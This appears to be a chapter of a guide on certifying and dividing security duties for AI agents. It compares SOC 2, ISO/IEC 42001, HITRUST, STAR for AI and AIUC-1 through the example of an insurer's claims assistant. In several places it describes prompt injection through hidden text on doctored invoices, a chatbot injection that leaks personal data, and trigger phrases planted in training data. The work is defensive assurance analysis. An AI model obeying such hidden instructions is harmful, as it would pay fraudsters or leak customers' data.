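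ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know and how they should plan their work, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits these bodies, and Schellman (2026), an auditing firm, reports that it was the first body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements make auditors more likely to understand how an attack using a doctored invoice works and to ask sensible questions about the builder's tests, but the audit itself is still not a test.

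Accountants who assess AI systems face the same limit. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Jackson of the accounting firm EY explains that auditors start from ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but have to supplement them, alone or with software developers. The NIST framework is guidance on managing risk, and Zeltser notes that it has no direct route to certification. A builder that calls its assistant "NIST certified" based on that framework is claiming a certification that does not exist.

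### HITRUST and STAR for AI

HITRUST, a US organisation whose certificates are common in health care, offers an AI security certification that covers the AI system more directly. The certification, introduced in late 2024, adds as many as 44 AI-specific requirements to one of HITRUST's ordinary security assessments. An outside assessor examines a defined environment, including the AI system the company has deployed in it, and scores how fully the company has put each control in place. HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work and issues the certificate, which lasts one or two years depending on the underlying assessment.

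For the claims assistant, the assessor might check that the builder filters incoming text, limits what the assistant can access, and records what it does. These checks are more specific than a judgement about the firm's procedures for managing AI. An assessor can confirm that a filter exists and is switched on, but measuring how many hostile invoices get past it requires test attacks, and HITRUST does not run its own.

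The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers post assessments of their security. STAR for AI extends the registry with the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. At the first level, the supplier fills in a questionnaire based on the matrix. The second level involves an outside party and builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A listing can therefore be based on anything from the supplier's own answers to an audit by a certification body, and the insurer has to open the entry to see which. The matrix may be more useful than the listing, since a builder can use it as a free checklist without joining the registry.

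In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance also began listing AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, which makes them easier to find and compare. Listing does not involve retesting the agents.

### A certificate for a single agent

Unlike the other schemes, AIUC-1 involves someone attacking the agent before it gets the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up funded by venture capital, launched the standard in 2025. A certificate covers only the product or agent it was issued for. For example, CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained one for aIQ Capture, an internal agent that interviews staff by voice and summarises what they know.

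AIUC-1's requirements fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Aguardic, a compliance company, counts 49 requirements, while Zeltser refers to more than 50 controls. These figures could both be right, since one requirement can involve several controls and AIUC revises the standard. Clients should check which release a certificate refers to. According to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, every requirement maps to an existing standard, and the scheme adds controls for agents to what companies already do. Schellman lists the standard's sources, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the OWASP list for LLM applications, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI.

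All seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory. They include limits on the data an agent can reach and measures to stop leaks between customers, both of which matter for an assistant that looks up policies. Aguardic counts nine security requirements, which cover third-party adversarial testing, detection of hostile inputs and input filtering. Only some of these are mandatory, so the insurer should ask the builder which optional ones it left out.

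Aguardic separates requirements that automated controls can enforce from those that companies can meet with the right documents and procedures alone. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, where documentation alone can be enough.

An independent auditor and AIUC divide the checking. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate. Schellman describes the same split, in which AIUC does the technical evaluation and Schellman collects the audit evidence and reports on it.

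The auditor repeats the full audit every year, and AIUC retests the agent at least quarterly in between. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, calls the testing continuous in *AIUC-1 Explained*. Quarterly testing is far more frequent than most schemes require, but it leaves long gaps for an assistant whose model or instructions may change in any week. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also request the latest quarterly results.

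AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, went through more than 5,000 simulations to get its certificate. The simulations cover privacy, safety, security, reliability, accountability and social harm together, so the total doesn't show how thoroughly any one kind of attack was tested. If 500 of them were independent attempts to attack the system with instructions hidden in documents, and all failed, the success rate of that attack would very probably be below about 0.6%. If all 5,000 had tested that attack, the limit would be 0.06%. If many of the 500 were versions of the same trick, the limit would be higher than 0.6%.

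Schellman and Sensiba describe the size of the test but don't give the share of attacks that succeeded. The insurer needs that figure and the number of distinct attacks that went through the route its own customers would use, which for the claims assistant is an emailed invoice.

Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigour but "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

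### Objections to AIUC-1

Zeltser raises three questions about AIUC-1, two of which also apply to SOC 2. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents, tools and data flows to submit. A builder could get certification for a version of the claims assistant that reads emails but cannot make payments, then sell the insurer a version that can. Zeltser recommends that buyers check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the documents refer only to "the agent", the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

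The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. In the SOC 2 market, Zeltser writes, promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the reports' credibility. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani makes a somewhat similar promise in Schellman's announcement, saying the partnership makes the process "faster and more efficient". An audit can be efficient without being lenient, and the split of work limits the damage a lenient auditor could do, because AIUC runs the attacks whichever auditor the vendor picks. Such an auditor could still accept thin documents, or fail to notice that the code in production differs from the code AIUC attacked.

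The same split creates the problem that Zeltser considers most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

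AIUC also accredits the auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, an accreditation body that did not write the standard decides who may certify against it. For AIUC-1, Sensiba received provisional accreditation, audited the customer-service company Cresta while AIUC observed, and then became a full assessor. Accreditation bodies normally observe audits, and doing so is a sensible check on competence, but it does not establish independence here because AIUC also collects the customer's fee.

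Like AIUC, HITRUST holds several of these roles. It writes its own framework, reviews its assessors' work and issues its own certificates. Combining these jobs also has an advantage, since one body can hold every assessor to the same standard and does not have to compete for customers with laxer certifiers. AIUC differs from HITRUST in selling insurance, which AIUC's founders use in their defence.

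### Who would pay if a certified agent failed

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had a similar incentive in the nineteenth century. It inspected boilers and paid out when one it had insured exploded, so a careless inspection could cost it money.

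The reply works only if AIUC bears enough of the loss. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the policy based on the test results. This suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk, and AIUC's own share is unclear. In a common arrangement, a firm called a managing general agent designs, prices and sells the policies, while insurers pay the claims. When claims run high, the agent loses commission and perhaps the insurers' backing, but not the full amount of each claim.

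A rough calculation shows how much the share matters. Let *F* be what the certifier earns from one certificate, *q* the chance that a weak agent causes an insured loss that year, *L* the size of the loss, and *s* the share that the certifier pays. Certifying a weak agent then costs the certifier *s* × *q* × *L* on average, and the threat of losses outweighs the fee only when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *F*.

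Suppose a certifier charges £20,000 to certify a weak AI agent that has a 2% chance of causing a £2 million loss (these figures are invented). If the certifier covers the whole loss, it expects to pay £40,000 and should turn the agent away. If it covers a tenth, it expects to pay £4,000 and profits by certifying the agent. It breaks even at half, so it has a financial reason to refuse only if it covers more than that. This calculation leaves out income from selling the insurance policy, which increases the incentive to certify, and damage to the certifier's reputation, which reduces it.

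Insurance also gives the certifier a financial reason to be careful only about losses that a policy covers. If a vendor gets the certificate but doesn't buy the insurance, or the loss is excluded or exceeds the policy limit, AIUC pays nothing. Before giving the founders' reply much weight, the insurer buying the claims assistant should ask AIUC what share of losses it bears, who carries the rest, and what the policy excludes.

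### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched, but the magazine is a better authority on its launch status.

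Combining a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 tests in one report makes sense in principle. The examination would cover the builder's staff and procedures, and the tests would cover the agent. An insurer would otherwise have to request two documents and check that they describe the same system. Companies have already begun to collect these documents themselves. Fieldguide (2026), for example, holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report.

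The partnership also partly answers Zeltser's complaint that the standard rests on AIUC's authority alone. The AICPA has long supervised a market in audit reports, and its members must follow professional rules on independence. But SOC 2 auditors already follow those rules, and the vendor still chooses and pays them. Whether the partnership reduces AIUC's own conflict of interest depends on terms that the pilot may still change, especially who runs the attacks and who decides that an agent has passed.

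More companies also have a stake in the success of the AIUC-1 standard. KPMG, whose own agent has met the standard, plans to join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape it. Technical standards rely on input from the companies that use them because those companies know where the practical problems are, but the companies also have an interest in requirements that their own products can pass.

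### The schemes applied to the claims assistant

The table compares the schemes as they stood in December 2026. The periods are the usual ones, and a particular certificate may differ.

| Scheme | What it judges | Who judges | Does anyone attack the AI? | How long the result lasts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of a company's controls | Accounting firm | No | Describes one date | Whether the controls go on working |
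| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of those controls | Accounting firm | Not as part of the standard examination | Describes a past period, often 3–12 months | How the model responds to hostile text |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management system for information security | Certification body | No | Three years, with yearly audits | Security of any particular product |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Certification body; ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for it | No; the auditor checks the firm's own testing procedures | Three years, with yearly audits | Any minimum resistance to attack |
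| HITRUST AI security | Controls around a deployed AI system | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | No; the assessor checks controls | One or two years | How often attacks get past the controls |
| STAR for AI | Controls set out in the AI Controls Matrix | The supplier itself, or an outside party at the second level | No | Yearly update for self-assessments; otherwise follows the underlying certificate | Independent checking, at the first level |
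| AIUC-1 | One agent | AIUC tests and certifies; accredited firms audit the evidence | Yes, at least quarterly | One year | Changes since the last test, and the client's own settings |

Suppose the software firm holds a SOC 2 Type II report, both ISO certificates and an AIUC-1 certificate for the claims assistant. The insurer then has reasonable evidence that the firm controls its code, manages its staff's access and has thought about AI risks, and that an outside tester has tried to manipulate the assistant. This is much more than most software buyers get, but the documents cover only the builder's side of the system.

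The insurer's settings affect what an attack can do, and the builder's certificates do not cover them. For example, AIUC may have tested the assistant with a payment limit of £50, which the insurer then raised to £500. The insurer could seek AIUC-1 certification for the installed assistant, as KPMG did for an agent that it runs itself. The audit would then cover the insurer's settings, but the insurer would need another audit every year.

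The model can also change between tests. If AIUC retests every 13 weeks and the model provider replaces the model at a random point between two tests, the new version will run for an average of six and a half weeks before AIUC tests it.

Some risks would remain even if the insurer kept every certificate in the table current. For example, a repairer could dishonestly add £40 to a genuine invoice, and the assistant could pay it. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, the assistant follows its rules, and every control works as the auditors found it, but the insurer still loses the money because none of these schemes covers whether repairers charge honestly.

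| Risk to the claims assistant | Closest certificate or report | Why it falls short | What would give the insurer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer gives the assistant an account that can edit bank details | The builder's AIUC-1 certificate | It covers the configuration that the builder submitted | A direct test of the live account's permissions |
| A repairer inflates a genuine invoice | None | The assistant behaves as designed | Comparison with market prices and audits of repairers |
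| The model changes the week after a test | AIUC-1 quarterly retest | Up to three months may pass before the next one | Tests that run automatically after every change |
| Someone planted a rare trigger phrase in the model's training data | AIUC-1 adversarial tests | Testers are very unlikely to guess the phrase | Payment limits that hold whatever the model writes |
| A tired clerk approves a doctored claim above £500 | The insurer's own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if it has one | The auditor checks that a review step exists, not how well this clerk performs it | Doctored claims placed in the clerk's normal queue |
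| Losses exceed what the insurer can tolerate | None | Certifiers do not set the insurer's appetite for loss | A named manager's written decision, with a limit on total daily payments |

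## How frameworks and contracts divide the work

The builder's certificates don't cover the insurer's settings, and most penetration tests don't cover the cloud company's machines, so someone still has to look after both. Cloud companies had to divide security work with their customers long before they hosted language models, and most schemes for AI systems build on the rule they adopted.

### The cloud rule and its AI versions

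Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon protects the buildings, hardware and software that run its cloud services, which it calls security "of" the cloud. Customers protect what they put there, which is security "in" the cloud, and their share of the work depends on what they rent. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to update the operating system, maintain its applications and configure the firewall. A customer that rents only storage leaves the operating system to Amazon but still decides who can open the files.

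AWS calls some controls shared, meaning that AWS and the customer are each responsible for them on their own systems. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, while customers patch their operating systems and applications.

Microsoft divides duties between itself and the customer according to the type of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines. With platform as a service (PaaS), it also rents the operating system and tools, and writes its own application. With software as a service (SaaS), it rents a finished application. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the customer is always responsible for its data, user accounts, devices and settings.

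For AI, Microsoft adds a platform layer for the model and the machines it runs on, an application layer for the software built around the model, and a usage layer for what people do with it. Microsoft writes that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though a provider may offer some controls as settings for the customer. In its training material, Microsoft makes customers responsible for addressing prompt injection through input validation, access controls and monitoring. The provider may filter some attacks, but a customer who builds an agent on Microsoft's service cannot rely on the filter alone. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for the legal and safety compliance of the agents they create, and names finance and insurance among the domains that call for extra care.

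These schemes divide duties between two parties, but the claims assistant involves at least four. The cloud company treats whoever holds the account as "the customer". If the software firm holds the account during the build and transfers it to the insurer at handover, the insurer takes on all the customer's duties that day, including any its staff don't know about.

The Cloud Security Alliance uses more roles. Its catalogue now has 247 control objectives, with guidelines for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, cloud service provider and AI customer (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The builder of the claims assistant is an application provider. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) define that role as "responsible and accountable" for controls in whatever it develops.

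The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, released in June 2026, set out the insurer's own duties. The insurer should ask suppliers for penetration test results and a list of components, and request a new list after a major model update. It should check whether the supplier's safeguards meet its own policy and ask for additional measures where they do not. It should also name separate owners for supplier risk, regulatory compliance and fitting the system into the business. For model providers, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year and a designated person or team for each audit finding.

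The guidelines are weakest on testing, where a division of work would help most. For the penetration testing control, the Cloud Security Alliance gives every role the same instructions, which are to schedule tests at intervals and after major changes and to use qualified, independent testers. The insurer would get several overlapping tests if all the parties to the claims assistant followed these instructions, and none if each assumed that another had ordered one.

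The section on shared responsibility also contains an error. The control concerns the "Shared Security Responsibility Model" (SSRM), but the guidance below it expands SSRM as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". A firm that followed the guidance literally could write a policy on supplier risk without dividing duties with its suppliers.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The most detailed attempt so far is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS Open. The Coalition's governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. The announcement lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). These companies know how AI systems fit together, but several of them sell the models and platforms for which the framework defines duties.

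The main principle is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts components into five layers and lists the evidence that should exist for each.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party in the evidence list | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance, training of users | The organisation using the system | AI policy, risk register, training records, audit reports |
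| 2. Information | Which data the system uses; staff use of unapproved AI tools | The using organisation and the model provider | Privacy assessments, descriptions and history of datasets, consent records |
| 3. Application | The software around the model, its tools and its safeguards | The application developer and the agentic provider | Design documents, safety tests, tests of human override, logs of agent behaviour |
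| 4. Platform | Hosting and serving the model | The platform provider and the model provider | SOC 2 reports, safeguard settings, register of models |
| 5. Model provider | Training the model and protecting its supply chain | The model provider | Model cards, training data documents, red-team reports |

A model card is the maker's published description of a model, including its intended use and known limits. An agentic provider supplies the software that lets a model plan steps and call tools.

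The Coalition for Secure AI assigns duties to eight roles, which it calls personas. Data providers supply data and track its origin. Model providers train models, and model-serving firms run them for others. Platform providers supply the underlying machines and services. Agentic platform providers supply the software for building agents, and application developers use these parts to build products. Governance staff set the rules and acceptable levels of risk, and users follow the rules and report anything odd. A company can have several roles. The insurer supplies the policy records, governs the assistant and uses it. The builder would also become an agentic platform provider if it wrote its own agent software instead of buying it.

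The division then varies with the hosting arrangement. The table gives the customer's side of the Coalition's matrix.

| Layer | Finished application (AI-SaaS) | Managed platform (AI-PaaS) | Agent platform (Agent-PaaS) | Rented machines (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
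| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

Duties also shift as an agent gains autonomy. The Coalition for Secure AI describes six levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At level 0 the system only provides information, and at level 1 a person starts each action. A person approves the agent's plans at level 2, watches it work at level 3, and handles only exceptions at level 4. At level 5 people review its decisions afterwards. The organisation using the agent is primarily accountable for its actions at levels 0 and 1. At levels 2 and 3 accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer, who has to build the approval steps or the limits. At levels 4 and 5 the developer shares that accountability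 with the agentic provider. At every level, the organisation remains accountable for deciding how much autonomy the agent has.

The claims assistant operates at two levels. A clerk approves each payment above £500, which is level 2. Smaller payments go through unless something looks wrong, which is closer to level 4. If the insurer raised the threshold to £5,000, many more claims would move to level 4. The builder and the agentic provider would then answer for the assistant's behaviour on those claims, though neither chose the new threshold. A builder might reasonably want a contract term requiring its consent to such a change.

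The Coalition for Secure AI also asks for more evidence when an agent has more freedom. At levels 2 and 3, it asks for quarterly tests of the ways people can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, it asks for a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment, regular reviews of the agent's permissions, and full logs of its actions.

### The Coalition's prompt injection example

The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates the layers with a prompt injection that gets past a customer-facing chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for the safeguards, input checks and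 access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and planning for incidents.

The Coalition wants these assignments to replace an argument about fault with two narrower questions, which layer's controls failed and who owns each repair. That would help the insurer after a similar attack, such as white text on an invoice that gets the claims assistant to email a stranger another customer's address. Investigators would check whether the policy lookup accepted a request for a record that did not belong to the sender. If it did, the builder has a specific fault to repair. If the insurer had asked for an assistant that could read every policy in any session, the insurer has a fault to repair too.

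Some of the four duties are more useful against the attack than others. The model provider can only reduce the risk and publish what it knows, while an access check in the policy lookup would stop this leak. The builder and the insurer therefore have to do most of the practical work, even though all four parties are formally accountable.

### Problems with the framework

Eleven of the 20 cells on the customer's side of the matrix contain the word "Shared". The Coalition for Secure AI, much like AWS, defines this to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations. Most of the shared cells fit that definition. On a managed platform, for example, the customer designs the application and its safety systems, and the provider supplies development tools. Two parties can share a layer without breaking the one-party rule if each component has only one responsible party.

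The rule fails in a few places. In its separate table for the kinds of text that reach a model, the Coalition marks the documents that an application retrieves on a managed platform as "Shared", with no further split. Accountability for an agent's behaviour at levels 4 and 5 is also shared. Retrieved documents are a common route for injections, and highly autonomous agents can do the most damage, so the rule fails where the insurer would most want it to work. The provider's side of the matrix is also hard to use, because all 20 of its cells contain "Provider-managed", including the seven where the customer supposedly has full accountability and gets no default controls.

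Under the same table, accountability for a doctored invoice depends on how the invoice reaches the assistant. If the assistant reads it straight from an email, it is user input, for which the customer is accountable under every hosting model. If the application first stores the invoice and retrieves it later, it is retrieved context, for which the developer is accountable when the assistant is a finished application. The insurer would need to know which route the builder coded to work out who is accountable for the fraud.

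For application design, the Coalition for Secure AI marks the developer as accountable and the using organisation as responsible. In project managers' responsibility (RACI) charts, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. By that definition, the insurer would design the claims assistant and the builder would answer for the design, which is backwards. The Coalition may mean only that the organisation specifies what it wants and configures the result. But a contract that copied the Coalition's chart would give the builder a plausible excuse for a bad design.

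Tool safety has a similar problem. The framework's role descriptions give the agentic provider primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use and the application developer a supporting role. Its application-layer chart makes the developer accountable for plugins, data connections and safety systems, with the agentic provider in support. The claims assistant's most dangerous tool is the payment function, and the builder and its agent-software supplier could each cite a page that puts the other in charge of it.

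The framework also suits a developer that keeps maintaining the system after delivery. Builders of bespoke systems often leave after handing over the system, and somebody else must then patch the code, read the logs and test the off switch. The Coalition for Secure AI allows roles to vary from one system to another, so the insurer could take over as application developer, but it would then be accountable for code it did not write and may not be able to read. The Coalition's examples of minimum evidence from vendors cover model providers, platform providers, agentic providers and sellers of finished applications, but not a contractor that builds one system for one client.

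The Coalition for Secure AI sets no consequences for failure. It leaves liability, enforcement and duties to repair to law, contracts and internal policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their contracts at each boundary between layers. Its plan for adopting the framework starts with 30 days of assessment, then a month for adding responsibility matrices to contracts. The Coalition predicts faster responses and fewer disputes over blame but offers no measurements, so the case for the framework so far rests on reasoning.

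### Duties in a SOC 2 report

The builder's SOC 2 report already contains part of a division of work, in two lists that clients often skip.

One part of the report lists the complementary user entity controls, which the builder assumes each client will carry out. For example, the builder might restrict access to the claims assistant through user accounts and assume that clients close the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor checks the builder's controls but not the clients'. If a former claims clerk at the insurer still has a working login, the assistant can be insecure even though the report is accurate. The insurer should therefore assign each item on the list to a named person. For the claims assistant, the list might include reviewing who can change the payment limit, protecting the mailbox password and reporting suspicious payments to the builder.

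The other list covers the builder's suppliers, known as subservice organisations. For suppliers that the builder has carved out, the report describes only what the builder assumes they do, such as keeping intruders out of the data centre. To check that the cloud company does this, the insurer needs that company's own SOC 2 report, which will contain another list of client duties. Those duties fall on whoever holds the cloud account.

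Independent audit evidence may not extend to the model provider. The Coalition for Secure AI includes a SOC 2 Type II report in the minimum evidence it asks of platform and agentic providers. It asks model providers for model cards, training data documents, bias evaluations, red-team results and a list of software components, all of which the provider can write itself. An insurer that wants an auditor's opinion on how the model provider handles claimants' data has to ask for one.

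### Who may test

Each supplier's published terms limit what testers can do to its systems. AWS does not require approval for penetration tests of resources in a customer's own account, but it forbids customers to test the AWS services themselves or infrastructure outside that account. In June 2017, Microsoft dropped its requirement for advance approval for Azure, but not for its other cloud services. Azure testers must still follow Microsoft's rules.

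Microsoft's rules apply equally to the owner of the resources and its agents, including hired testers. Microsoft may interrupt an attack in progress even if it is part of a valid test. The testers should log any interruption, because otherwise the report may credit the claims assistant with stopping an attack that Microsoft stopped. An older version of Microsoft's rules bans testing other customers' assets and accessing data that is not wholly the tester's own. The test accounts used to check for leaks between customers must therefore all belong to the client or the builder.

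Some services do not allow customers to run penetration tests. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* prohibit them on its contact-centre service because of the risk of damage. AWS does its own testing and refers customers with security requirements to their account team. If the insurer handled its claims correspondence through this service, its testers could attack a separate copy of the builder's code, but not the whole route that a customer's message takes.

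Load tests on the same service need written approval from AWS at least two weeks in advance, must run between 6pm and 6am local time, and require an emergency contact. Even with approval, the customer is responsible for any damage to AWS, other customers or outside parties. AWS may suspend the account of a customer that runs a load test without approval. Testers who want 3,000 attempts without a successful attack, to show that the success rate is low, could easily produce enough traffic to fall under these rules.

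Before it hires testers, the insurer therefore has to list each supplier whose system they will touch, check that supplier's terms, and settle who pays if a permitted test breaks something. Only the owner of the cloud account can authorise tests of what runs there, so if the insurer takes over the account at handover, the builder loses the right to test its own work unless the contract preserves that right.

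### Terms that fill the gaps

The Cloud Security Alliance says a service agreement should cover at least security requirements, the division of duties, change management, logging, incident handling, the right to audit and to have a third party assess the service, termination, data privacy and resilience. For AI customers, it adds insurance, indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and financial remedies for disruption. The list names only the subjects, so the parties have to set the figures themselves. A contract cannot remove duties that the law places on a particular party, such as those of "providers" and "deployers" under the EU AI Act.

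Rights to test and to audit should be separate contract terms. An audit right may let the insurer read the builder's records but not attack its systems. A testing right should cover the version in use, allow the insurer to choose the testers, and require the builder to give them accounts and documents. The builder, which may serve other insurers from the same servers, needs notice of tests, a confidential report and a ban on touching other clients' data.

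The Cloud Security Alliance tells AI customers to set repair deadlines according to risk, and everyone to track each weakness with an owner, a severity and a due date. It also calls for a test after each repair to confirm that the attack no longer works. The claims assistant needs more than one deadline. For example, the insurer might have to stop automatic payments within an hour of a serious finding, while the builder might have ten working days to change the code.

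The contract should also state what counts as repaired. Neither the builder nor the model provider can guarantee that the model will no longer obey hidden instructions, so the contract should instead require, for example, that no wording on an invoice can change the account that gets paid. The builder can meet that requirement with ordinary code, and the testers can check it. Such a requirement also reduces arguments about whose flaw it was, because the builder owes the same result whether or not the model provider improves the model.

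How retests are paid for affects how carefully the builder works. Suppose that each retest costs £3,000 (all figures here are invented) and the builder can choose between a quick repair and a careful one. If a repair fails, the builder tries the same kind again, so the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance that each attempt works.

| | Quick repair | Careful repair |
|---|---|---|
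| Chance that a repair works | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of each repair | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Builder's average cost if the insurer pays for retests | £1,667 | £2,222 |
| Builder's average cost if the builder pays for retests | £6,667 | £5,556 |

The quick repair is cheaper for the builder if the insurer pays for the retests, but the careful repair is cheaper if the builder pays. The two firms also spend less in total when the builder pays. But a builder that also chose the testers might look for lenient ones, so the insurer should choose the testers and bill the builder.

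That arrangement is fair only when the builder's work has failed. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for new penetration tests after "major system changes" and for contracts that set out notice, approval and rollback of changes, but the parties could disagree about what counts as "major". The test scope already lists the events that require a new test, so the contract can specify who pays after each one. The insurer would pay after it raises the payment limit or connects another mailbox, and the builder after it adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. Deciding who pays after a new version of the model is harder, because the model provider causes the change and will not pay for the insurer's test. It makes more sense for the builder to pay, because it selected the model and can include the expected cost in its maintenance fee. The builder should also agree to tell the insurer before it switches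 versions, which it can do only if the model provider gives it notice.

Suppliers usually cap their liability, often at a sum based on their fees. Suppose the builder's cap is £120,000 a year. If 300 doctored invoices each get £500 out of the claims assistant, the insurer loses £150,000 and can recover at most £120,000 from the builder, even if the builder accepts the blame. The insurer can reduce this exposure by limiting total daily payments. If an attack could go unnoticed for *t* days and the daily limit is *D*, the loss cannot exceed *D* × *t*. The highest daily limit that keeps losses over a three-day weekend within the cap is £40,000, which still allows 80 payments of £500 a day.

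The builder's suppliers will limit their liability too. If the builder accepts £120,000 of liability to the insurer but can recover only £10,000 from the model provider, it must cover the difference itself, which a small software firm may not have the money to do. The insurer may therefore care more about whether the builder is insured than about a high liability limit in the contract.

None of this changes the insurer's position with its own customers. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost in 2024 and, according to the Coalition, had to pay the passenger $812.02. If the claims assistant tells a policyholder that a claim is approved, the insurer may have to honour the promise first and pursue the builder afterwards.

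### Duties for the claims assistant

The following division is one workable arrangement. It assumes that the insurer owns the cloud account and that the builder chose the model and has a maintenance contract. "Answers for it" means that this party has to explain to the others why the task was late or badly done.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which records the assistant can read and how much it can pay | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
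| Write and maintain the payment rules and access checks | Builder | Builder | Insurer |
| Train the model and publish its known weaknesses | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
| Protect the machines and keep customers' systems apart | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Configure the cloud account, storage and mailbox | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Test the assistant before handover | Builder | Builder | Builder |
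| Check suppliers' testing rules and obtain permissions | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Test the installed system | Hired testers | Insurer | Insurer |
| Carry out the client duties in the builder's SOC 2 report | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Obtain reports from suppliers carved out of that report | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Test the off switch every month | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
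| Stop the assistant during an attack | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Repair a breach of the agreed payment rules | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Retest that repair | Hired testers | Insurer | Builder |
| Rerun recorded attacks on a new model version | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Approve the new version for live claims | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Retest after the insurer changes a setting | Hired testers | Insurer | Insurer |
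| Tell customers and regulators about a leak | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Accept the risk that remains | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Maintain the code after the builder's contract ends | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The label "Insurer" is still too vague for daily work, so the insurer should replace it with a job title in each row. The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to switch the assistant off.

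The task in the last row is the easiest to forget, because skipping it causes no problems on the day the builder leaves. To take over the code, the insurer needs the source, the threat model, the recorded attacks and the login details for every supplier, which are much easier to get while the builder is still waiting for its final payment.

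## Why builders usually build to standards and do not certify

A builder can write, test, repair and hand over the claims assistant without getting it certified, and builders usually work this way when they make a system for one client. Five arguments of varying quality support the practice, but most of them weaken once a builder sells the same product to many clients.

### The arguments for stopping at the standard

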